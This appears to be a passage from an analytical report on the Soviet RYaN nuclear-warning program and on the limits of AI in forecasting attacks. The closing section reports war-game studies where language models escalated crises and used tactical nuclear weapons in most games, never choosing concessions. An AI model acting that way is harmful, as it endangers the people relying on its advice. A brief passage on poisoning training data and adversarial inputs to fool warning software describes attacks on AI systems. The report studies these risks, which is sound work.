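Military and economic specialists built the model around 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know the specific elements but reported that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves.

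The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and gave the Soviet Union a score on the same scale.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

Reports from the model reportedly went to the Politburo once a month.

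KGB analysts treated a low score as a warning because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. But the score contained no direct evidence of an American decision to attack. A fall in Soviet currency reserves could lower it, and so bring the supposed attack closer, without anyone in Washington doing anything. American growth could lower it too. If Soviet power had stayed the same after 1984 while American power grew by an eighth, the score would have dropped from 45 to the critical level:

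45 ÷ 1.125 = 40

If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to the Board's report, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. Censors blacked out the words just before this statement, so readers cannot tell who made it or how that person knew. The Board found no sign that the model was tied to any military plan, or that the Politburo had based contingency plans on it.

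Such an attack should also be called "preventive" rather than "pre-emptive", because a low score showed only that the Soviet Union was weak, not that an enemy attack was imminent. In a preventive war, a country fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

The Board tried to work out what the model would have shown. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about 1,500 of the 6,100 warheads they needed. This is a reasonable estimate of what worried Soviet planners, but the model calculated something different, a score that included the labor force.

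Events later tested the KGB's assumption about American intentions. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the United States did not attack.

### The catalogue of signs

The worldwide watch began in 1981. Early that year, the KGB used a computer program to forecast world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a monograph published by the CIA. In May, Yuri Andropov, then KGB chairman, told a closed meeting of KGB officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. KGB stations abroad received their first instructions in November.

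The signs themselves are in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survives in East German files. It covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defense and the economy, and in each area it breaks a broad task down into things an officer could see. The first political task, for example, was to discover a decision to attack. The National Security Council might hold an emergency meeting before such a decision, and one sign of a meeting would be an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House. Other signs included:

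- officials suddenly leaving dinners and receptions at the same time
- former presidents arriving in Washington
- blood drives spreading to suburbs and rural areas
- the largest museums closing
- mass slaughter of livestock, with the meat put into long-term storage
- big banks moving assets to Switzerland
- crews loading nuclear weapons onto bombers that were not part of the alert force
- bans on military leave

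Any warning analyst would want to know that more bombers were being armed and sent on airborne patrol, but the United States took both steps in October 1962, when Kennedy was not planning a surprise attack. It also rushed two missile submarines out of Holy Loch. All three steps are in the KGB's catalogue of warning signs.

Some entries were almost impossible to disprove. A museum closure counted even if the museum said it was doing repairs, because the repairs might be a pretext, and so did troops at increased readiness, even if NATO said they were on exercise. "Anti-Soviet propaganda" was also a sign, and in the early 1980s an officer could have reported more of it almost every month. The catalogue has no list of signs that would count against an attack, such as a president going on vacation.

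Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, note that some of the warning signs, including the slaughter of livestock, mirrored the Warsaw Pact's own war preparations. They think the method suited an earlier age, when countries needed time to mobilize, and suggest that its designers may have drawn on Hitler's 1941 attack on the Soviet Union.

In August 1984 the KGB general Lev Shapkin discussed the agency's list of signs of a nuclear attack with East German intelligence officers in Berlin. Their chief recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). Shapkin pointed out that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might not produce all the signs. He wanted to list only steps that an attacker could not skip.

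The catalogue was therefore better at detecting a United States that was readying all its forces out of fear than one that was planning to attack with the weapons it already had on alert.

It also remained long. By 1986 there were 292 signs, and East German intelligence said it could cover 226 of them to some degree. Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had ranked the signs or given them weights, and nothing to show how many would have to appear before the KGB predicted an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 226 had a 1 percent chance of appearing on a given day for innocent reasons, independently of the others. On average, officers would see two signs a day. The chance of seeing at least one would be:

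1 − 0.99²²⁶ ≈ 0.90

A KGB duty officer would have had something to worry about nine days out of ten.

### Reports made to order

Oleg Gordievsky, who secretly worked for Britain inside the KGB's London station, called RYaN a vicious circle. Schaefer and colleagues recount that officers abroad had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it." The reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more.

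Such reports were worthless as evidence. By Bayes' rule, an alarming report should not change anyone's estimate of the danger if the officer would send it whether or not he believed it. Moscow could have discounted the reports that officers doubted if it had known which ones they were, but officers had little reason to admit that they thought a report was nonsense.

The KGB seems to have seen part of this problem. According to Wolf's memorandum, field officers received tasks based on the list but not the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid stock phrases. This would have made it harder for them to repeat the list back to Moscow, though they could still guess what their superiors wanted to hear.

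American intelligence may have made things worse. The Board quotes the FBI as saying that US agencies had given some double agents material that could suggest the United States was able and willing to strike first. The KGB could have received such material from several agents and thought it had independent confirmation.

The KGB also had no real cases to show which signs mattered. It could at least have checked its list against the American alerts of 1962 and 1973 to see how many signs appeared when no attack was coming. In the East German files, Schaefer and colleagues found a passing reference to the risk of false conclusions, but no evidence that anyone had fully dealt with it.

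### Was the system working in 1983?

RYaN is central to many accounts of the Soviet alert during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* that RYaN could not have triggered the alert, because it was then "little more than a fledgling research and development project".

The best evidence for his view is the Stasi's record of talks held a month before the exercise, *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983). Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German visitors that the Soviet side had made no central decisions about RYaN. His staff had seven binders of ideas and knew of thousands of possible signs, but they had not settled where to put the center that would assess them.

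The KGB set up a division for this work only in July 1984. It earmarked 300 posts for RYaN, 50 of them in the new division, and wanted technology that could process reports in real time. Shapkin warned the East Germans that, in Soviet experience, computer projects might never be carried out unless their designers first solved software and compatibility problems. This warning appears among Shapkin's own suggestions in Wolf's memorandum, though Schaefer and colleagues treat it as Wolf's jibe at Soviet computing.

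Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, thinks much of the confusion arose because Gordievsky and the Board probably mistook the model that scored national power for a separate computer system that the KGB was trying to build for its warning signs. The scoring model was in use years before the warning system, which he argues did not begin to work until 1984 and may never have worked fully.

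This fits what Kryuchkov told the East Germans, so the KGB probably never had a computer that could turn its warning signs into a reliable forecast. But officers were collecting signs well before 1984. The London station received a detailed list of tasks in February 1983, and in October Kryuchkov said that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. An alarming cable could frighten someone in Moscow without going through a computer. According to Fischer, Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that information from RYaN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

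### Did Soviet leaders believe it?

The Board called Soviet leaders "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare. It suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. But two pages later it said the model's influence on the Politburo's thinking "is not clear". The second statement is easier to defend because the Board had little direct evidence of what the Politburo discussed.

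Soviet leaders' private remarks suggest that they were worried but not convinced that an attack was coming. In July 1981, two months after he launched the watch, Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough military superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

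Some people who ran RYaN thought it was pointless. Wolf wrote in his memoirs that it was a burdensome waste of time, though he followed orders and built an East German version. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, called it "window dressing" and said it amounted to regular reports that no country was about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. Bakatin took over in 1991, so he is a better witness to what RYaN had become than to how leaders saw it in 1983. By September 1987, RYaN's monthly report on signs of a "sudden nuclear missile attack" was covering NATO's plans to eliminate missiles.

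RYaN could be a bureaucratic routine for the people who filled in the forms and still worry the people who read the results. It probably reinforced a fear that Soviet leaders already had, but there is no good evidence that it led them to any particular military decision. Schaefer and colleagues even suggest that the anxiety it fed may have helped push Moscow toward disarmament under Mikhail Gorbachev.

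### Would a better computer have helped?

A faster computer could have added up the 40,000 elements more often, but the total would still have rested on the assumption that weakness invites attack. Better software could not have recovered the doubts that officers left out of their reports. A more polished system might have been more dangerous, because a score of 45 looks like a measurement even when people chose the weights behind it.

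Most of the remedies would have been organizational. The KGB could have asked officers to say how much they believed each report, looked as hard for signs of peace as for signs of war, and let people outside the program challenge its assumptions. These measures would help any warning system that depends on human reports, whether or not it uses a computer.

RYaN is much weaker evidence about how leaders would treat an automated warning system that worked. Soviet leaders may never have received a computer forecast based on the warning signs, so their behavior cannot show whether they would have trusted one too much. The case also cannot show whether automation made the autumn of 1983 more dangerous. According to Miles, the claim that RYaN raised an alarm over Able Archer still rests on Gordievsky's testimony. Gordievsky was describing telegrams between KGB officers, not computer output.

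## How well can AI read the signs of a coming attack?

Today's AI is far more capable than the KGB's computers were, but how well it reads warning signs depends on the task. It is good at finding large objects in known places, and it can combine data from hundreds of sensors. In 2026 it roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. But nobody has shown that a machine or a person can reliably predict a nuclear attack.

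### Finding submarines, bombers and launchers

Software compares a new satellite picture with earlier ones of the same place and flags whatever differs. This works well for submarines in port and bombers on an airfield, because they are large and analysts already know where to look. A program can also check every base a satellite photographs, while human analysts have to choose which ones to check.

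Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI survey, reports that China equipped its Jilin-1 observation satellite with AI in 2022 and reached 95 percent precision in identifying small objects. According to the survey, another Chinese satellite with AI tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, and a third, Taijing-4 03, captured images of the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, using radar, which works at night and through cloud. These reports are secondhand, and some of the details must be wrong, because Saalman dates the tracking of the carrier to May 2022 but cites an article published that April.

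The 95 percent figure also needs care because precision, the share of a program's detections that are correct, depends on how common the object is. A hypothetical program might recognize 95 percent of missile launchers and mistake 5 percent of other trucks for launchers. In a test with 1,000 of each, it would make 950 correct detections and 50 false ones, so its precision would be 95 percent. In a region with 100 launchers and 10,000 other trucks, it would make 95 correct detections and 500 false ones, and its precision would fall to 16 percent. It would still help analysts, who would have 595 vehicles to check instead of 10,100.

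Mobile launchers are the hardest of these targets, because crews can hide them under trees or in tunnels, and most satellites see any one place only briefly. Mishra and Reiner (2025) say that computer vision provides real-time monitoring of mobile launchers and nuclear submarines, but they give no test results in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, their primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank. The claim is hard to believe for submarines on patrol, because satellite cameras cannot see them.

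### Combining many sources

The clearest example of AI in an American warning center is NORAD's Pathfinder system. According to Mishra and Reiner, it combines data that NORAD used to keep in separate systems, from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, so operators can now assess threats faster.

Pathfinder belongs mostly to tactical warning, where automation is decades old. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) traces this automation to the computers that processed American air defense radar data in the 1950s. By the 1970s, satellites were using automated recognition to distinguish a missile's heat from the background. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect AI to confirm threats faster and with fewer false alarms. They call this "strategic warning", but much of what they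 describe is detecting missiles already in flight.

Radar tracks are fairly easy to combine because they all give positions, speeds and times. Strategic warning draws on satellite pictures, intercepted calls, agents' reports and official announcements, which are harder to combine because they have no common unit. A program can also count one source twice, as human analysts sometimes do, and its users may find the mistake harder to spot.

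Language models can read and translate far more text than any team of analysts can. Mishra and Reiner say such systems can detect subtle changes in communications that might indicate a change in alert status, but they give no example of a system doing so.

### What did the 2025 study find?

The most detailed public study of AI for strategic warning is *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, which Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) wrote for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, and the security center of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of literature, looked at commercial tools, and interviewed academics, companies and people in the American and British governments who produce or use forecasts of conflict. The study covers coups and political crises as well as military attacks.

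An April 2025 paper concluded that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy. The models it covered fell into three groups.

| What the model predicts | How far ahead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How unstable a country will be | Years | Often tells analysts what they already know, such as that Niger is less stable than Denmark |
| The outcome of an expected event, such as an election | Weeks to months | Sensitive to changes in the data |
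| Where events will happen | Days to weeks | Works only for small, closely watched areas |

The models that predict locations are the most relevant to nuclear alerts. Companies and governments were already using them to track troops in Ukraine and around the Taiwan Strait. A few days' notice is enough to bring most forces to higher readiness.

Balakrishnan and colleagues identified a lack of good data as one of two main obstacles. Conflicts are rare, researchers record them inconsistently, and governments in some regions collect no data. Most datasets held a few dozen or a few hundred cases, but the study's interviewees wanted tens of thousands. Weather forecasters have a much easier job because even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which they have measured many times.

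The other obstacle was that individuals are hard to predict. A leader may act on impulse, listen to a new adviser or lie. A person nobody is watching can also trigger a crisis, as a Tunisian fruit seller did when he set himself on fire before the Arab Spring. Some interviewees doubted that AI would ever be able to predict exactly when a conflict would begin.

The study mentions two apparent successes. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and an American military program, Raven Sentry, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The Taliban case is better evidence because there were many attacks to learn from. Human analysts also predicted the invasion of Ukraine, and one correct prediction is weak evidence unless the company also publishes its false alarms.

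Balakrishnan and colleagues thought AI would be most useful for tracking signs of risk across more data and for working out possible outcomes immediately after a shock. In both cases, an analyst still has to decide what the results mean.

### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasting has improved a great deal since that study. In one test, ForecastBench, AIs estimate the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have read the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Software generates others from databases, including one on armed conflict, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

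The best AI systems had probably matched "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute compared new AI with an old human result. The institute itself says that its method of comparing results across that gap becomes less reliable over time.

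Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly runs a live contest between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs, and the results largely answer this objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores below, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
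| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals won again in summer 2026, but the gap was so small that two equally good teams would show one at least as large about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual program, so the best people still had an edge. In a separate Metaculus contest that September, an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

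In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

Some interviewees in the 2025 study thought that human experts could spot a new conflict more efficiently than AI. These results mean that is no longer a safe assumption for questions that can be answered from public information. But even the best human forecasters cannot reliably predict flashpoints, so matching them does not make AI reliable at it.

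The tests also differ from a nuclear crisis in ways that probably make AI look more capable than it would be in one. For its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already combines many people's judgments. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A program could therefore do well by staying close to it. A government weighing secret intelligence would have no market price that reflected that intelligence.

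Leaders also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival would disperse its missiles if they loaded their bombers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these forecasts among the tasks on which nobody yet knows how well AI's success will hold up.

Very rare events are a problem for any test of forecasters. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening. One forecaster correctly puts it at 1 percent, and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If nothing happens, the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten gets the better score. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, the chance that none of the events happens is:

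0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the worse forecaster would win more than a third of the time. A program could match superforecasters on hundreds of ordinary questions and still be badly wrong about the chance of nuclear war, and that error would barely affect its score.

### Which governments use AI for warning?

American officials have said the most in public. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Hays writes that the command has begun to explore such uses, but that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the parts of its nuclear command system where critical decisions are made.

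Saltini and colleagues go further and call it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. They partly cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the American nuclear weapons laboratories to test or use the companies' models there. That is weak evidence about warning, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run warning centers. Pathfinder is better evidence, but it combines sensor data and does not judge whether a government intends to attack.

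China's official statements are vaguer. In a November 2025 white paper, the government listed strategic early warning among the capabilities it was building and said that humans should control all "relevant weapons systems". Saalman's evidence of use comes from procurement records and press reports. In 2020, Chinese military units ordered software to analyze satellite images and process text in several languages, but the contracts don't show whether warning analysts rely on it. Researchers at the air force's early warning academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles, which would help only after a launch. Saalman infers that AI will help China's missile force sift data quickly.

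Indian officials avoid discussing the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Saalman notes that a long 2022 defense ministry report on military AI did not contain the word "nuclear", and that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss it with her. Her examples of Indian technology are mostly indirect. India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, have a French device that processes airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. The device could help a pilot on a reconnaissance flight, but it isn't a warning system.

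Much less is known about Russia and Pakistan, which Saalman's survey does not cover. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's command system as a vast network from the Cold War that needs modernizing, and Pakistan's as smaller and more centralized. Russia may well add AI as it replaces old equipment, but that is a guess. The lack of public evidence does not show that either country has avoided using AI.

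### Why is nuclear war a hard case for machine learning?

Most machine learning programs need examples of what they are supposed to recognize, but no nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another. A program that always reported "no attack" would be right about every past alert but would miss a real attack.

Developers can train a program on substitutes for data on nuclear attacks, but none matches such an attack exactly. Conventional invasions involve large armies that a nuclear attack would not need. Records of past alerts would teach a program to recognize frightened governments as well as aggressive ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose eventually building a simulation that would combine real and artificial data and run thousands of times. It could help analysts think of possibilities they had missed, but its wars would start for the reasons its designers expected.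 The KGB's model of national power also depended on its designers' expectations.

Past crises are also a poor test for a language model, because its training data probably includes how they ended. A model that correctly predicted a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 might be repeating what was in that data. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes such leaks of later information as a persistent problem in tests of geopolitical forecasting. It cites an experiment in which telling a model to pretend not to know the outcome did not reliably work.

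An attacker, unlike a cyclone, tries to fool the forecaster. Before the 1973 war, Israeli analysts had come to expect a surge of troops during Egypt's yearly exercises. A program trained on those exercises would have learned the same pattern and might have classed much of the real build-up as normal. Better software would not have fixed this, because the training data would have correctly recorded the earlier surges as exercises.

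Governments may also try to deceive the software directly. Balakrishnan and colleagues list hidden, poisoned and corrupted data among the hardest technical problems, and Mishra and Reiner say that making AI reliable against such attacks is still difficult. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that suggested a country could protect its nuclear forces by attacking an enemy's sensors, using AI to mislead its detection systems, or practicing strategic deception. The aim was defensive, to keep missiles safe from a first strike, but the same methods would make it harder for a rival's warning analysts to see that those missiles were staying where they were.

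Even a genuine sign can lose its value once the side being watched knows that someone is looking for it. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention that data from dating apps can reveal where troops are moving. A commander who learns this can take away the soldiers' phones or send the phones elsewhere.

Suppose again that 1 percent of crises involve preparations for attack, and that a certain sign appears in 90 percent of those but only 1 percent of other crises. If the sign is missing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose attackers learn to hide the sign, so that it appears in only 10 percent of real preparations. When it is missing, the true chance is about 1 in 110, but a program trained on the old data will still estimate 1 in 1,000.

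## What would automated warning change about the decision to raise an alert?

An automated warning system could analyze satellite pictures, intercepted messages and news every day and score how likely each rival is to be preparing an attack. No government has announced such a system for nuclear warning. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat". But strategic warning depends on intelligence analysis, so AI could affect an alert decision even if no one has built a nuclear warning system.

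### More time, or an earlier alert?

The main argument for automated warning is that it would give leaders more time. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AI could spot attacks or unusual activity sooner and leave longer to respond. Suppose a country needs 48 hours to ready its forces. With 48 hours' notice, its leaders would have to order the alert at once, but with 72 hours they could first spend a day checking the evidence and talking to the rival.

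Leaders wouldn't know how much time they had, because strategic warning seldom comes with a date. If they received it three days before an attack, they might still fear that the attack was hours away and raise the alert immediately. Better warning software would then only make the alert start a day sooner and last a day longer, giving the rival an extra day to notice it and respond.

Faster warning also has a drawback. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, one of whom argued that slow human channels such as diplomacy can help to calm a crisis. Leaders could still use the hours that software saves for more checking, but they would probably have to decide this before a crisis began.

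Better warning could also prevent alerts. In 2022 the United States saw that Putin's nuclear order had not led to noticeable force movements, and it did not change its own alert level. Software that checked every known base each day could provide such reassurance more often. This may be its most useful contribution, because leaders hear nuclear threats far more often than anyone prepares a nuclear attack.

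### How many false warnings would there be?

Suppose the software scores ten rivalries once a day, and on an ordinary day it has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly reporting that an attack is in preparation. The expected number of false warnings in a year is:

10 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 3.7

Suppose also that, across the ten rivalries, a state really prepares to launch a nuclear attack once a century, and that the software has a 90 percent chance of detecting the preparations. These numbers are invented too, and a real attack may be much rarer.

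| False-alarm rate per score | False warnings per century | Chance that a given warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,650 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 365 | about 1 in 400 |
| 0.01% | 37 | about 1 in 40 |
| 0.001% | 4 | about 1 in 5 |

Software that was right on 99.9 percent of ordinary days would therefore produce about 400 false warnings for every real attack it caught. A government that raised its alert after one warning in ten would do so every two or three years. The United States has had four publicly known worldwide alerts since 1959, or about one every 17 years.

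The false warnings would cluster. A large exercise might set off the software several days in a row, so a year's warnings could come from one or two episodes. False warnings would also tend to come in tense periods, when rivals actually move their forces and leaders are most ready to believe the worst.

A warning from the software doesn't have to lead to an alert. It can send analysts back to the evidence, and four extra reviews a year is not much work. Human analysts raise false alarms too. Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official whose paper the Federation published with its summary, thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the partly automated system the United States already uses. But Long was writing about missile detection, where software can learn from many past launches, and infrared and radar sensors can check each other. Strategic warning software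 has no record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, and there is usually no second sensor that can confirm or rule out an attack.

### Would leaders trust the score too much?

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an American model that forecasts how China would react if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 percent chance that China launches large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance that it does nothing, a 10 percent chance that it destroys the base on Guam with a nuclear weapon, and a 2 percent chance that it hits Hawaii with one.

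Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, made up these figures to show how such a model could help. But the model could also mislead, because China has never faced such a strike and nobody could check whether the 10 percent should have been 3 or 30.

False precision matters for alerts because a small difference in the estimated probability can change the decision. In the alert game described earlier, a government should hold if it sees a 30 percent chance that its rival will raise its alert level, but should raise its own if it sees a 35 percent chance. A government can't base that choice on a score of 35 that could just as easily have been 15 or 55.

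Still, a rough number may be better than a vague word such as "imminent", because two analysts who give 5 and 40 percent know that they disagree. The danger is greater when leaders get a score without the reasons for it. Researchers at SIPRI warn that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, early in the Iraq War. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. In flight simulators, people using very good but imperfect automation missed problems it had not flagged and sometimes trusted it over their own training.

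People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing mistakes.

Which of these would happen with warning software probably depends on its record. If it gave four false warnings a year, officials would learn to ignore it, much as Elazar's apparent mistake in May 1973 weakened his case that October. If it ran for ten years before giving its first warning, they might believe it too readily, because none of them would have seen it fail. They would also know that ignoring a correct warning would be far worse than ordering a needless alert.

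Leaders deciding whether to raise an alert usually have hours, which gives them a better chance than a Patriot crew to question the machine. But they have to know that a machine was involved, and John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that they may not. He is particularly concerned that output from language models used outside the nuclear command system could enter nuclear assessments without attribution. A president might then mistake a model's summary for an analyst's judgment.

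### Deceiving the software

Shanahan also expects adversaries to use faked recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation to manipulate the signs that warning analysts watch. Horowitz and colleagues write that an attacker can also alter an input so that a neural network misidentifies it with high confidence, or tamper with the training data so that the software learns the wrong patterns.

The obvious reason to interfere with an automated warning system is to hide an attack. An attacker might also cause false warnings so that the victim would ignore a real one. A third party might want two enemies to go on alert against each other. In 2008 a hoax telephone call was enough to make Pakistan's military prepare for an Indian attack.

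Human analysts fall for tricks too, but automation could make a successful trick easier to repeat. An input that fools a program once will probably fool it again until somebody notices and fixes the flaw, and it may fool every warning center that runs the same program.

### When each side's alert becomes evidence of attack

Long suggests that software assessing a possible missile attack could quickly take in intelligence on the adversary's readiness and patrols. This makes sense, because a radar report of missiles is more believable if the adversary has just armed its bombers. But if the adversary was only taking precautions out of fear, those precautions would also make a false alarm more convincing. If both sides used such software, each side's alert could raise the other's estimate of the chance of attack.

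The earlier Bayes example shows how this could happen. In it, the dispersal of bombers raised the estimated chance of attack from 1 to 8 percent. Suppose country A's software picks up a false sign of the same strength, and A disperses its bombers as a precaution. B's software detects the dispersal, its estimate also rises from 1 to 8 percent, and B disperses its bombers too. If A's software then treats B's move as an independent sign, its estimate rises from 8 to 45 percent.

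But B moved only because A did. If B would answer A's dispersal 90 percent of the time when planning an attack and 80 percent of the time when only afraid, A's estimate that B is planning an attack should rise only from 8 to 9 percent. The software can make that correction only if it has data on what A's own forces have done and when B could have seen it. For the same reason, Grabo wanted analysts to include their own side's moves in their chronologies. Governments don't always share this information internally. In 1969, even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not know the purpose of the alert he was running.

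The size of the effect depends on both countries' software. Suppose A's score rises by *a* points for every point that B's rises, and B's rises by *b* points for every point that A's does. If *a* times *b* is less than 1, a false rise of 10 points in A's score eventually grows to:

10 ÷ (1 − ab)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total is about 13 points, which is little cause for concern. If both are 0.9, it is about 53. If their product reaches 1, the scores keep rising until they hit the top of the scale or someone intervenes. Neither government would know the other's setting, so neither could calculate how close they were to that point.

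One government can break the loop by not reacting to the other's alert. Brezhnev did this in 1973 when he refused to mobilize, and in most of the known cases one country's alert did not set off another. Software would make the loop more likely mainly if leaders found a rising warning score harder to disregard than Brezhnev found the American alert.

### What did language models do in simulated crises?

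Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis, which is different from testing whether they can predict one. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some escalation that was hard to predict, even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results.

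Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The 21 games comprised six between each pair of models and one in which each model played itself. The players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The game sometimes simulated an accident by making an action more extreme than the player had chosen, and it told only that player.

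The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. They saw the descriptions but not the numbers that Payne used for scoring. Some of the rungs were:

| Value | Option | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Withdraw unconditionally and pay reparations |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Send all forces back to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum Conventional Effort | Fight an all-out conventional war |
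| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Nuclear Posturing | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attack the capital and population centers |

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its lesser choices. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear step, even just signaling, the other backed down only 25 percent of the time.

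The rules help explain these results. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so escalation generally helped a model win. The ladder is also a poor guide to real alerts. It puts nuclear signaling above all-out conventional war, but the United States raised its nuclear alert in 1962 and 1973 without fighting the Soviet Union. It also has no option for quietly dispersing bombers to protect them. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

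The effect of deadlines is more relevant to warning. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a fixed deadline and won 75 percent of those with one. Its median peak on the ladder rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the different stories that came with them. But a warning that an attack may be hours away also sets a kind of deadline, so a model that gives restrained advice on an ordinary day might give very different advice after a warning, when leaders would most want to consult it.

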